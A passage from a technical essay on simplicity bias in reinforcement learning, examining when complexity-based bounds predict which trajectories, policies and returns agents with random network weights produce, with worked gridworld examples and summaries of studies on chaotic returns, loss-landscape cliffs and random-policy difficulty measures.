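With fixed walls, the staircase had a probability of 1/16. If the walls change on every run, a particular 20-step path also requires the right walls, so its probability falls to about one in three million. The limit of 2^(−17.6), which failed for fixed walls, now holds, apart from a small allowance for the generator. But the path is rare because of the walls, and the rule that the agent follows is as common as before.

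Noise during a run has the same effect. If a screen in a room shows one random bit per step, then after 1,000 steps any particular record has a probability of at most 2^(−1000), whether the agent stood still or walked in circles. The bound is correct and far from vacuous, but nearly all of those 1,000 bits describe the screen. Treating the screen's bits as part of a fixed environment would make the run deterministic and add 1,000 bits to K(E), making the bound vacuous again.

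The theory of Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues requires each input to always give the same output. They expect it to fail if genes switch on at random and changing surroundings also affect the result. When Hamzi and Dingle (2024) added increasing measurement noise to a simple dynamical system in *Simplicity Bias, Algorithmic Probability, and the Random Logistic Map*, the slope relating log probability to complexity flattened from −0.12 to −0.04.

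The usual remedy is to score something that the noise doesn't determine, such as how often an agent reaches the exit across many levels. A program can calculate that frequency from the policy and the generator without describing any single level.

### Short programs with random-looking output

An environment can have a short description and still produce observations that no ordinary compression program can shorten. Suppose a game draws one of 52 cards at each step with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long random-looking sequence. The seed is always the same and the agent can't affect the draws. Every 1,000-step run then produces the same sequence of cards, so that sequence has probability 1. Its true complexity is low, since the generator and the seed reproduce it. But a compression program would need about 5.7 bits per card, so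 the practical formula with a = 1 and b = 0 would give the sequence a probability of at most 2^(−5700).

Here the estimate is wrong rather than vacuous. As Alaskandarani and Dingle explain, if a complexity measure misses a pattern, the output appears far above the estimated bound. A better compression program may not help. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) measures information for observers with limited computing time, and proves that the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator has nearly maximum entropy for any observer restricted to polynomial time. Without the seed, such an observer can't in practice distinguish the cards from true noise.

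Pseudorandom outputs weaken the bound's predictions less if they are rare. In *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024) studied the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x with μx(1 − x), where μ is a fixed parameter. They produced 25-bit strings by writing 1 whenever x was at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With μ = 4 and a starting value of 1/3, the string has a very short description, but its Lempel–Ziv complexity is like that of a random string. Yet when they drew both μ and the starting value at random, a million samples followed the bound closely. They infer that no single pseudorandom string was common. If an agent's environment has a fixed seed, however, the same pseudorandom sequence occurs for every setting of the weights, so it is not rare.

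A short program can also fail to show simplicity bias because it preserves too much of its input. The Bernoulli map doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Recording whether each value is at least one half gives the binary digits of the starting number, so random starting numbers make every string equally likely. The logistic map behaves similarly when μ is fixed at 4. Its strings had an average estimated complexity of 16.4 bits, compared with 16.2 for random strings and 3.4 when μ ranged from 0 to 4. Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias can occur only if complex inputs can produce simple outputs, which means the map must discard information.

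An environment that magnifies small differences between policies could prevent this in the same way. The paper's quick check is to compare the spread of complexities among sampled outputs with the spread among random strings. This takes far fewer samples than estimating the probability of each output, because many outputs have the same complexity. As a rule of thumb for how much bias is necessary, Alaskandarani and Dingle add that the largest probability divided by the smallest should exceed the number of possible outputs.

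### Environments that funnel runs into a few end states

In some environments, almost all differences between policies have no effect on the outcome. If a floor has a pit near the start, most policies may lead the agent into it, and the run can end in only a few ways. With four possible endings, two bits are enough to specify any of them, and the unknown constant in the bound may be larger than that. The bound then allows each ending almost any probability. In the MountainCar task, for example, nearly every random network got the lowest score.

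A very simple map can also send many inputs to the same output. One of the circulant matrices that showed simplicity bias sent a large share of its inputs to all zeros. Dingle and colleagues suggest this may be why the usual way of predicting the slope failed there, and they fitted the line to the data instead. In the logistic map, restricting μ to values below about 3.57, where the system settles into regular cycles, left fewer distinct strings, and they followed the bound less clearly.

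Funnelling can resemble simplicity bias when failure produces simple outcomes. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues note that, in the tooth model, a complex tooth requires finely tuned parameters, while development can fail in many ways that leave a simpler tooth. An agent that falls into a pit likewise leaves a short, repetitive record. But if a game ended every run by playing the same 1,000 bits of arbitrary data, nearly every trajectory would be complex, whatever the policy.

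Researchers don't need a complexity bound for a handful of outcomes, because they can count how often each one occurs. In 10,000 runs with random weights, an outcome with a probability of 1% occurs about 100 times, which is enough to estimate that probability to within roughly 10% of its value. If the behavior before the pit matters, researchers can score that part of the run separately.

### Conditioning on the environment

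One could object that the vacuity test should use the conditional bound, 2^(−K(τ|F,n)+O(1)), instead of the map-free bound. The conditional bound holds for every deterministic environment with a fixed run length, however detailed the environment is, and it gave the right limit for the staircase.

This reply is correct, but it makes the prediction mostly about policies. By the argument about longer runs, K(τ|E) is at most the complexity of the simplest policy that produces τ, plus about log₂ T, so the conditional bound removes the environment's contribution.

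Biologists have tested a related idea. Dingle, Novev and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting phenotype transition probabilities via conditional algorithmic probability approximations*, asked what happens when a random mutation changes one letter of a gene. A phenotype is a trait that genes produce, such as the folded shape of a molecule. Let x be the phenotype before the mutation, y the phenotype after it and f the map from genes to phenotypes. Their bound is

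P(x→y) ≤ 2^(−K(y|x,f)+O(1)).

If f is simple, it drops out, leaving K(y|x). The new phenotype is then likely only if it is simple or similar to the old one. But if f can be arbitrarily complex, they point out, someone could choose an f that gives these probabilities any values. The environment creates the same obstacle for agents.

The main test used many generated RNA sequences, each 40 letters long, that fold into the same shape. Each sequence was mutated at one random position. The probability of a new shape fell as its conditional complexity rose, with a fitted slope of 1.1 compared with a predicted slope of 1. The new shape's complexity on its own predicted its probability poorly. For pairs of shapes drawn in proportion to their probability, conditional complexity identified the more probable one 86% of the time.

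Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues extended the test to five harder maps, with three standards of success:

1. Probability tends to fall as conditional complexity rises.
2. The upper edge of the data is also roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale.
3. The theory also predicts the slope of that line.

In the circadian model, 99% of the starting points met the first standard and 99% of those met the second, but the predicted slope was right in only 14% of the cases that met both. The tooth model also usually met the first two standards. In a model where square tiles assemble into just 22 possible shapes, only 53% met the first standard. In a simplified model of protein folding, the statistics looked favorable, but the data formed two separate clusters with almost nothing between them, and the paper treats the result as inconclusive.

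The most relevant result for agents comes from a random-matrix map with 15 input bits and 15 output bits. The map showed no ordinary simplicity bias, yet 89% of the starting points met the first standard for conditional bias. The correlation was weak, averaging about −0.2, and the slope prediction succeeded in about 30% of all cases.

The paper suggests that this map has medium complexity. Its 225 entries hold a few hundred bits, which is more than any input contains. A map that assigned an output to each of the 32,768 inputs at random would take up to about 490,000 bits to describe. The matrix is therefore complex enough to hide the link between complexity and probability, but it has enough structure for similar inputs to give related outputs.

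These experiments condition on the starting phenotype rather than the map, so they don't directly test K(τ|E). For agents, they suggest a substitute for conditioning on the map. A researcher could record one run, change the policy slightly, and measure the complexity of the new trajectory given the old one. The first record already contains the walls that the agent met, so describing them again adds little complexity. This measure could predict the effect of a small change to an agent, but not how an agent with random weights would behave.

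### Estimating conditional complexity in practice

Both biological papers estimate conditional complexity with a subtraction:

K̃(y|x) = K̃(xy) − K̃(x).

A researcher compresses x alone, then x followed by y, and subtracts the first compressed length from the second to estimate the extra length needed to describe y once x is known. For true Kolmogorov complexity, the corresponding relation is accurate to within logarithmic terms.

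Lempel–Ziv compression would probably estimate K(τ|E) badly if x were the simulator's code and data and y were the trajectory, because it finds repeated stretches of text and can't run the simulator. The staircase depends on walls in 20 cells scattered through the file, and no stretch of the file looks like the path. The estimate would stay near the unconditional complexity, although the true conditional complexity is at most about four bits.

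A better method is to replay the run inside the simulator. The simulator supplies the observations, so only the agent's actions need encoding. A prediction program assigns a probability to each possible action given what the agent has observed so far, and encoding the action it took requires −log₂ of that probability in bits. The total for all the actions plus the length of the prediction program is an upper limit on K(τ|E), apart from a constant for the replay procedure. For the staircase, the program is the two-entry table, which takes four bits, and the actions add none.

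*From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines a conditional measure for a similar purpose. In image classification, it measures the information needed to predict a label from an image, not the information needed to generate the image. Neural networks can serve as the prediction program, and *The Algorithmic Regulator* lists them among the practical options, along with Lempel–Ziv compression and tables built from the outputs of small computers. That paper uses the same method for every condition in a comparison, so that differences in the estimates don't come from the method.

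Replay requires a complete simulator, including the starting state and the seeds of any random events. No such simulator exists for an agent that browses the web or works in a hospital. The estimated limit can also be too low, because a weak prediction program overstates K(τ|E). A common trajectory may then appear nearly impossible.

Someone with a perfect simulator could run random networks in it and count the results instead of using the bound. The bound would still be useful for rare events. A million runs would almost certainly miss a trajectory with a probability of one in a trillion, but a complexity estimate could still place a limit on that probability. However, Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues say the main attraction of their method is that it makes predictions without details of the map, and they expect methods that use those details to be more accurate. Conditioning on the environment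 gives up much of the advantage of not needing those details.

The table matches each kind of environment to the condition it breaks and a remedy that researchers could use.

| Environment | Condition broken | Usable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A few fixed rules, no noise, many possible outcomes | Usually none | Use the map-free bound and check it on samples |
| Fixed, with a lot of arbitrary detail | The map must be simple | Replay the run in a simulator, or condition on an earlier run |
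| New complex level for each run | Each setting of the weights must give one output | Score averages over many levels |
| Short program with pseudorandom output | Outputs must not fool the compression method | Supply the generator and its seed |
| Dynamics that preserve or magnify differences in the input | Probabilities must be strongly uneven | Score a coarser outcome that many runs share |
| Most runs end in a few states | There must be many outputs | Count the endings, and score earlier behavior separately |
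| Noise throughout the run | Each setting of the weights must give one output | Score frequencies or averages over repeated runs |

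## How feedback merges some policies and separates others

An agent's environment can make very different policies behave identically and nearly identical policies behave very differently. When policies merge, their shared trajectory becomes more probable, because random weights that encode any of those policies will produce it. When policies separate, their combined probability is spread over many trajectories.

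### Different policies, same trajectory

On the four-by-four board, an agent that goes right three times and then up three times visits only six cells before it collects its reward. Any policy that makes those moves in those six cells produces this trajectory, whatever its moves in the other nine, so 4^9, or 262,144, policies share it. If all 4^15 policies were equally likely, each would have a probability of about one in a billion, but the trajectory would have a probability of 4^(−6), or one in 4,096.

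A trajectory therefore doesn't show which actions the policy would take in states the agent never visited. The run shows only 12 of the policy's 30 bits. The other 18 would matter if the agent started in a different cell or were pushed off its path.

The same count works for any run on the board. If all policies are equally likely, a trajectory that visits k different cells has probability 4^(−k). Someone who knows the board can describe the trajectory in about 2k bits by listing the move in each visited cell. So trajectories that visit few cells are probable and easy to describe, even though no policy is more likely than any other. For example, the agent has a one in four chance of pushing against the left edge forever.

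This bias favors paths that visit few cells, but it doesn't favor regular paths in general. There are 20 shortest routes to the reward, and the most irregular of them is exactly as likely as three moves right followed by three moves up.

Random network weights favor simple policies, so in practice the policies would not be equally likely. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory is still the sum of the probabilities of the policies that produce it.

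### The policy-behavior map

*A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2014) gives a general account of merging. Its *policy-behavior map* takes a policy to the process it produces in the world. Unlike the closed-loop map, it starts from the policy and leaves out the weights.

Let w be the state of the world, s what the agent senses and a its action. Three sets of probabilities determine what happens next:

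- β(w;s) is the probability of sensing s when the world is in state w.
- π(s;a) is the probability that the policy chooses a after sensing s.
- α(w,a;w′) is the probability that action a takes the world from w to w′.

The world then moves from w to w′ in one step with probability

P(w;w′) = Σ over s and a of β(w;s) × π(s;a) × α(w,a;w′).

The agent's body counts as part of the world, and behavior means only the sequence of world states, so sensor readings and motor commands don't matter as long as the body moves in the same way. Two policies are *equivalent* if they produce the same behavior from every starting state, which happens exactly when their one-step probabilities agree for every w and w′.

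Because every starting state counts, this definition merges fewer policies than a single run does. In the bottom-left corner of the board, moving left and moving down both leave the agent where it is, and two moves also have no effect in the top-left and bottom-right corners. The four moves therefore have only three distinct effects in each of these corners. This leaves 3^3 × 4^12, or about 453 million, distinct behaviors, which is 42% of the number of policies.

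When actions have probabilities, there are infinitely many policies, so Montúfar and colleagues compare dimensions instead of counting policies. A policy for |S| sensor states and |A| actions takes |S| × (|A| − 1) numbers to specify, since the probabilities for each sensor state sum to 1. On the board, that is 15 × 3 = 45. The *embodied behavior dimension*, d, is the number of independent ways in which changing the policy can change the behavior. In each of the three corners, only the combined probability of the two ineffective moves matters, so d is 45 − 3 = 42. Because P(w;w′) is linear in the policy, a typical behavior has a family of equivalent policies. The dimension of that family is |S| × (|A| − 1) − d, which is 3 here.

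Sensors can merge policies too. Suppose a faulty sensor on the board also shows red or green at random at every step. A policy can respond differently to each color, so it takes 90 numbers to specify. But the agent's movement depends only on the average of its responses to the two colors, so d is still 42. For example, an agent that goes right on red and up on green behaves exactly like one that ignores the color and flips a coin to choose between right and up.

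Physical bodies often merge policies much more than the board does. A robot's knee can move only to a neighboring position in one time step, whatever the command, and its sensors can't distinguish many states of the world. Montúfar and colleagues also mention the Passive Dynamic Walker, a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a slope without a controller.

### Controlling a six-legged robot

If many policies are equivalent, a controller needs to represent only one from each family. Montúfar and colleagues calculate how large such a controller has to be for one type of network, the conditional restricted Boltzmann machine. It has binary inputs and outputs connected through a single layer of hidden units, and it chooses its outputs at random with probabilities that depend on the weights. They prove that m hidden units are enough to approximate every possible behavior if

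m ≥ |S| + d − 1.

Here |S| and d count only the sensor states that arise in the behaviors of interest. The proof treats the set of all policies as a many-sided solid. The policy-behavior map flattens this solid into one with d dimensions, and every point in the flattened solid comes from a point on one of the original's d-dimensional faces. A policy on one of those faces gives nonzero probability to at most |S| + d pairs of sensor state and action. The bound follows because a network with m hidden units can represent m + 1 such pairs.

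The paper tested the bound on a simulated robot with six legs and two motorized joints per leg. The robot's controller read the 12 joint positions and issued 12 commands ten times a second. With each value rounded to one of 16 levels, there were 16^12, or about 2.8 × 10^14, possible sensor states. A network that could represent every policy would need at least 8 × 10^26 hidden units, according to the paper.

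The target behavior was a tripod gait, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing forward. Montúfar and colleagues recorded 100,000 sensor readings from this gait. They discarded the rarest states, keeping 80% of the data, which left 63 sensor states. They estimated d at 3, so the bound was 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units.

For every size from 1 to 100 hidden units, they trained 100 networks to copy the gait and ran each one ten times for 30 seconds. The target gait covers 20.6 meters in that time. The best distance among the 1,000 runs at each size rose with network size and approached the target at about 65 hidden units.

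Almost all of the reduction comes from sensor states that never occur. The gait visits 63 states out of hundreds of trillions, and the policy's actions in the rest don't affect it. The number 65 is less certain than the reduction itself. The researchers chose the 80% cutoff by judgment, though before they had the results. They estimated d from recordings of the gait, which contain few of the actions the robot could have taken instead. Taking the best of 1,000 runs also measures what a network of each size can do rather than what it usually does.

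Physical connections can also replace some of the controller. In *Higher coordination with less control*, Zahedi, Ay and Der (2010) simulated chains of two-wheeled robots that could communicate only by pushing and pulling on each other. Longer chains with less capable controllers outperformed shorter chains with more complex controllers. The robots also coordinated better when each wheel had its own controller than when each robot had one controller for both wheels.

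Merging helps to meet one of Dingle and colleagues' conditions for the map-free bound, that there should be many more inputs than outputs. But the merged behavior can still be complex, as in the game that ends every run with the same arbitrary data. The embodied behavior dimension counts independent directions, not bits, and Montúfar and colleagues say that they are not concerned with the complexity of the behavior itself.

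### Small errors that grow

Feedback can also magnify small differences between policies. This is a familiar problem in *behavior cloning*, which trains a network to copy an expert's actions from recordings. The recordings show only the states the expert visited, so a mistake may take the network to a state where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the run. Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and a mistake at step t in a run of T steps spoils the remaining T − t steps. The expected loss, counted in spoiled steps, is then about εT²/2 when εT is small. With ε = 0.0001, it is about half a step in a run of 100 steps but about 48 steps in a run of 1,000.

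This quadratic growth is a worst case, because the network can recover from many mistakes. If it always gets back on course within five steps, the expected loss is at most about 5εT, which is half a step in the run of 1,000 and grows linearly with the run's length. The expected loss therefore depends on the environment and the network's ability to recover, as well as on the error rate.

Losses can also grow faster than quadratically. Suppose an expert's corrections stop a small deviation from growing, while an imitator's are slightly too weak and let it grow by 1% per step. The deviation is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. If the corrections are slightly too strong, the deviation shrinks. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, prove that in some environments the return lost to a small policy error grows exponentially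 with the length of the run, even though the error in predicting the expert's actions stays small.

They also found large effects of this kind in training. In Walker2d, a simulation of a two-legged walker, they trained networks on 1,000 expert runs of 1,000 steps each. The environment and the expert were deterministic, and the networks were the same type as the expert's. The imitation error fell smoothly, but the return swung widely, sometimes between one weight update and the next.

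Block and colleagues took a network that walked well and changed its weights slightly in two directions that training might have taken. The imitation error changed almost linearly, while the return varied erratically. The networks computed nearly the same function on the expert's states, but some walked and others fell. Block and colleagues suggest that the expert may walk close to losing its balance, so that a slightly different policy falls over.

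In a comparison of 278 variations of the training setup, the swings persisted with larger networks, standard regularization and more data, even when every training step used fresh expert runs. Smaller learning rates and larger batches helped, since both reduce the random variation in the weight updates. Averaging the weights over recent updates reduced the swings in every setup with little downside. This suggests that the expert's data contained enough information to learn to walk well, and that random variation in training kept moving the weights between good and bad policies.

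The size of the effect depends on the environment. Swings were milder in some other tasks, including a simulated humanoid task, and a separate check found little trouble with a simulated quadcopter, whose dynamics are smooth. In walking, by contrast, a foot either touches the ground or doesn't, so a tiny change in position can abruptly change the forces on the body.

### Fractal returns

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, work out when a small change in the weights can change the return disproportionately. They compare the rate at which trajectories diverge with the rate at which discounting shrinks later rewards. Their argument applies to runs that never end.

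1. Suppose a small change of size δ separates two trajectories, and the gap between them grows by a factor of e^λ per step. The number λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, and it is positive in chaotic systems.
2. After about ln(1/δ)/λ steps, the gap is as large as the environment allows. From then on, the two agents may earn very different rewards.
3. With a discount factor of γ, rewards at that point count for γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ) of their original value. This equals δ^α, where α = −ln γ/λ.
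4. The returns can therefore differ by up to a constant times δ^α.

If λ is smaller than −ln γ, discounting shrinks differences faster than they grow, and the return changes at most in proportion to the change in the weights. If λ is larger, α is less than 1, and small changes in the weights can have disproportionately large effects on the return. For example, with λ = 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, α is about 0.53, and making the change in the weights 100 times smaller reduces the limit on the change in return by a factor of only about 11. With a discount factor of 0.99, α is about 0.05, and the limit falls by only about a fifth. When α is less than 1, the graph of return against weights can be fractal, meaning that it stays jagged however far one zooms in, and has no slope for training to follow.

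The theorem sets an upper bound on how jagged the return can be, so the actual return may be smoother than the bound allows. For instance, if every action earned the same reward, the return would be constant even in a chaotic environment.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by choosing random weights for a small network, making random changes of different sizes to them and measuring the variance of the return. If the return is smooth, a logarithmic plot of the variance against the size of the change has a slope of about 2. They measured a slope of 1.98 for a single pendulum. For the acrobot, a chaotic pendulum with two links, they estimated α at about 0.43. The return of a hopping robot was almost a straight line at a discount factor of 0.8 but extremely jagged at 0.99.

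A truly fractal return requires an endless run. Wang and colleagues note that the return is smooth if the run is finite and the environment's dynamics are differentiable, though it can still vary so quickly that its slope is of little use in training. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) points out that the return is also smooth if the environment has a finite number of states. The paper studies how the randomness in common training methods smooths a fractal return by averaging over nearby policies, which may help explain why these methods often succeed anyway.

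A closed-loop map can separate policies in one region of the weights and still show simplicity bias overall. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent with a single weight θ observes a number s and takes the action θs, and the environment multiplies that action by 1 − s. The next state is θs(1 − s), which is the logistic map with θ in place of μ. For weights between 3.3 and 3.9, the return becomes more jagged as the discount factor rises. But Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues found a clear simplicity bias in the same map when they drew μ from the whole range between 0 and 4 and chose the starting value at random. Most of that range leads to a fixed point or a short cycle, so many values of μ merge into a few simple outputs.

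### Plateaus and cliffs

*Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) plotted the return around trained networks in 27 standard environments. In easy environments, a broad region of weights usually had high returns. Where rewards were rare, large regions were often completely flat, because small changes to the policy never brought the agent to a reward. Other regions were spiky and noisy.

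They repeated the process 18 times with new random seeds in each of four environments. The plots for a given environment looked very similar each time. This suggests that the environment largely determines where policies merge into a plateau and where they separate.

They also found *cliffs*, where the return holds steady or rises for a short distance along the direction that training would take and then drops sharply. Cliffs appeared occasionally in almost every environment, and some of the most extreme were in easy tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

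To see whether cliffs affect training, Sullivan and colleagues chose 12 networks near cliffs and 12 away from them, and trained each briefly with two algorithms. A2C follows an estimate of the slope directly, while PPO also limits how far the policy can change in one update. In one typical setting, A2C lowered the return by 7.0% near cliffs and raised it by 4.4% elsewhere. PPO changed it by 0.1% to 0.2% in either case. The limit on each update may explain why PPO avoids the cliffs, but the algorithms also differ in other settings, and the experiment didn't separate these causes.

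Most of these studies start from trained networks or from directions that training would take. But the bound on trajectories concerns random weights, and cliffs and jagged regions could be more or less common around those.

### What random weights do in test environments

Oller and colleagues sample random weights directly and define a task's difficulty as the share of random networks that solve it. If that share is p, finding a solution takes 1/p random networks on average. In CartPole, about 3% of the simplest networks solve the task, so finding one takes about 33 networks on average, and a sample of 100 would include at least one about 95% of the time.

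Good policies were much rarer in the other tasks. No random network came close to solving Pendulum, where the agent must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The best average score was −635, and a solution requires about −140.

The environment influenced the overall distribution of scores more than the network's design did, but the design mattered for the rare successes. In a version of MountainCar with continuous controls, the best network without hidden layers scored 0, while the best one with two hidden layers scored 96, above the 90 needed to solve the task. In the original MountainCar, removing the bias inputs from the simplest networks raised the cutoff for their top 0.1% of scores from −200 to −144.

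Networks with the lowest average scores failed on every run, and those with the highest succeeded on every run. Networks in between succeeded from some starting states and failed from others, so a single average can hide two very different kinds of run.

### Policy Information Capacity

Furuta and colleagues call the mutual information between the return R and the random weights Θ *Policy Information Capacity* (PIC). Its formula is

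PIC = H(R) − average over θ of H(R|Θ = θ).

H is Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The first term is large if different weights lead to a wide range of returns. The second is large if the return varies from run to run with the same weights.

Suppose the return in a deterministic environment is either 0 or 1. The second term is then zero, and PIC depends only on the share of networks that succeed. If half of them do, PIC is 1 bit. If one in 1,000 does, PIC is about 0.011 bits, because nearly all the policies get a return of 0 and so merge. PIC is also about 0.011 bits if 999 in 1,000 succeed, even though that task is trivial. If a coin flip decides the return whatever the agent does, both terms are 1 bit and PIC is zero.

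A variant, Policy-Optimal Information Capacity (POIC), uses whether the run was optimal instead of its return. A run with return r counts as optimal with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where r_max is the highest possible return and η determines how quickly the probability falls as r decreases. This gives more weight to differences among good runs.

To estimate both measures, Furuta and colleagues sampled 1,000 sets of weights for each of 56 network designs and ran each network 1,000 times. For PIC, they sorted the returns into 100,000 bins and calculated the two entropies from the counts. Across 12 tasks, POIC correlated at 0.81 with the average score of trained agents, compared with 0.37 for the variance of the returns. PIC was less successful at predicting the results of training but better at predicting the average score of random networks, with a correlation of 0.40.

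They also list reasons why the measures might fail. Both measures depend on the distribution of the random weights and describe only the region it covers. If the return behaves differently in regions that training reaches later, for example because of sudden changes in the dynamics, the measures may not reflect how hard the task is to learn.

### A test with robot arms

In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) tested both measures on tasks whose order of difficulty was already clear. In each task, a simulated robot arm had to move its tip to a random target. The first arm had a single 1-meter link, the second had a single 1.65-meter link, and the third had two links totaling 1.65 meters. The two-link arm is harder to control because its joints affect each other.

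With dense rewards, the agent received a penalty at every step that grew with its distance from the target and the size of its action. With sparse rewards, it lost one point at every step unless the tip was within 5 centimeters of the target. For each of the six tasks, Nkhumise and colleagues ran 10,000 random networks for 500 episodes each and also trained agents.

The table shows both measures. Higher values are supposed to mean easier tasks.

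| Rewards | Arm | PIC | POIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | One link, 1 m | 4.005 | 0.0026 |
| Dense | One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 0.0041 |
| Dense | Two links, 1.65 m | 4.200 | 0.0007 |
| Sparse | One link, 1 m | 0.085 | 0.0020 |
| Sparse | One link, 1.65 m | 0.071 | 0.0012 |
| Sparse | Two links, 1.65 m | 0.046 | 0.0009 |

With dense rewards, PIC ranks the two-link arm as the easiest and the short one-link arm as the hardest, but agents learned fastest with the short arm and slowest with the two-link arm. POIC correctly ranks the two-link arm as the hardest but puts the two one-link arms in the wrong order. It also rates the two-link arm as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones, even though the standard algorithm failed on the sparse version unless the researchers added a technique that learns from missed targets. Both measures rank the three arms correctly when all the rewards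 are sparse.

The differences are too large to be sampling error, and they remained when Nkhumise and colleagues changed the network's design and weight distribution. This suggests that random weights mostly cover a region of poor policies. Neither measure accounts for how training moves the policy out of that region, or for the new states the agent explores along the way.

The way PIC is calculated may contribute too. With 500 runs per network, the returns can fill at most 500 of the 100,000 bins. The estimated entropy for one network therefore can't exceed log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, even if its true returns are spread over many thousands of bins. PIC subtracts this entropy, so an underestimate makes PIC too large, and the error could easily be greater than the small gaps between the arms. It should matter mainly for dense rewards, where returns vary continuously. With sparse rewards, a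 50-step run has at most 51 possible returns, and PIC gets the order right. This estimation error can't explain the errors in POIC, which doesn't use bins.

### Return is not trajectory complexity

All of these experiments with random weights measure return, not the complexity of trajectories. Return merges policies even more than behavior does, because different trajectories can earn the same return. On the four-by-four board, the 20 shortest routes to the corner all have the same return. In MountainCar, a car that never moves and one that rocks back and forth without reaching the top both score −200. So a high share of low scores could come from simple trajectories, complex ones or a mixture.

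The studies don't show whether the most common trajectories are simple, or whether the bias weakens as the environment becomes more complex. To test both, researchers could run the same random networks in mazes that differ only in how much arbitrary detail they contain, count how often each short trajectory occurs, and compare the counts with the trajectories' estimated complexity.

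## Simplicity bias in the policy itself

One way to avoid the environment term is to study simplicity bias in the policy instead of in the agent's behavior. The weights determine the policy before the agent acts, so the environment can't affect how likely random weights are to produce a given policy.

### A bound without the environment

Let G be the parameter-policy map and π a policy. If the policy is deterministic and there are finitely many possible observations, G is a computable map and the conditional bound applies:

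P(π) ≤ 2^(−K(π|G,n)+O(1)).

Removing G from the exponent in the same way as before gives

P(π) ≤ 2^(−K(π)+K(architecture)+K(encoding)+K(n)+O(1)).

The encoding specifies what the network's inputs and outputs mean. On the four-by-four board, the inputs are two coordinates from 1 to 4, and the largest of four outputs determines the move. As with classifiers, a program for G only has to evaluate the network on every possible input, so it doesn't need any information about where the reward is or which cells are blocked.

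Each policy therefore has the same probability in every environment that uses the same encoding.

This works only if the set of observations has a short description. The set of all images a camera could record has one, even though the set is enormous. The set of all views inside a particular building does not, so defining policies only on those views could put as many as K(E) bits back into the bound.

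### From policies to trajectories

In a deterministic environment, each deterministic policy produces exactly one trajectory. Random weights encode only one policy at a time, so the probability of a trajectory τ is a sum over separate possibilities:

P(τ) = Σ P(π), over all policies π that produce τ.

No term in the sum is negative. For any single policy π that produces τ, it follows that

P(τ) ≥ P(π).

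This lower bound has no K(E) term. In the walled-grid example, the policy "right if free, otherwise down" produces a different staircase in each maze, and each staircase has a probability of at least 1/16 in its own maze, however long the staircase's description is.

The sum doesn't give an upper bound on P(τ) that is independent of the environment, because bounding P(τ) from above requires knowing which policies produce τ, and that depends on how the environment merges them.

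If chance also plays a part, each policy contributes its own probability multiplied by the probability that it leads to τ:

P(τ) = Σ P(π) × P(τ|π,E).

For exact trajectories, the lower limit may then be tiny. In the room with the random screen, if a policy has a probability of 1/16, the lower limit for any particular 1,000-step trajectory is only 2^(−1004). The limit is higher for coarse outcomes. If the same policy reaches an exit in 80% of levels, a random network reaches it at least 5% of the time.

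Researchers could use this to save work. Suppose they sample random networks without any environment and find that 100 policies account for 90% of the samples. They could then run just those 100 policies in each new environment. The results would give the probability of any outcome to within ten percentage points, apart from sampling error.

### Simple policies that random weights never produce

The lower limit depends on P(π), which may be low even when K(π) is low. Some simple policies may be rare, as some simple RNA structures are.

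When a network with tanh activations and no bias inputs controls a cart, it can't compute "always push right", one of the simplest policies there is, whatever its weights. Its single output pushes the cart right if it is positive and left if it is negative. Reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of the output, so an agent that pushes right in one state must push left in the mirror-image state.

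The policy "push in the direction the cart is moving" does fit the symmetry, and it solves MountainCar. This may help explain why the simplest networks in the experiments by Oller and colleagues did better on that task without bias inputs.

### Single policies and outcomes

Even if random weights always produced the simpler of any two policies more often, this wouldn't determine which of two outcomes is more likely, because many complex policies can lead to the same outcome.

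For example, suppose only one policy leads to outcome A. This policy takes 10 bits to describe and has a probability of 2^(−10). About a million policies (2^20) lead to outcome B, and each takes 25 bits and has a probability of 2^(−25). Each is about 33,000 times less likely than the policy that leads to A. But together they have a probability of 2^(−5), so B is 32 times as likely as A.

On the four-by-four board, reaching the reward by a shortest route is an outcome of this kind. There are 20 shortest routes, and 262,144 policies produce each one, for a total of about 5.2 million policies. Fewer than 2^20 (about 1.05 million) policies can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, because there are fewer than 2^20 such descriptions. At least 80% of the policies that take a shortest route therefore need at least 20 bits, and no policy on this board needs much more than 30.

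How much these complex policies contribute depends on how steeply a policy's probability falls with its complexity. In the strongly biased classifiers that Mingard and colleagues studied, a random network was about equally likely to fall at any level of complexity. If that held on the board, about a third of random networks would have policies of 20 bits or more. So even if each simple policy is more likely than each complex one, random networks may not usually be simple. To test whether they are, researchers have to measure the complexity of a sample of random policies.

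### Behavior in states the agent never visits

K(π) covers the agent's response to every possible observation, including those it will never make. On the four-by-four board, arbitrary moves in the nine unvisited cells can increase K(π) by up to 18 bits without changing the trajectory.

The mismatch is much larger with cameras. There are about 10^17,000 possible images of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades of gray, and nearly all of them look like static. K(π) depends on the agent's response to every one of them, so two policies that behave identically in every scene the camera will ever record can have very different complexities.

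One remedy is to measure complexity only near realistic inputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, do this in three steps:

1. Choose two real data points and blend them in varying proportions.
2. Run the network on each blend and fit a polynomial to its outputs.
3. Multiply the size of each coefficient by its degree and add the results.

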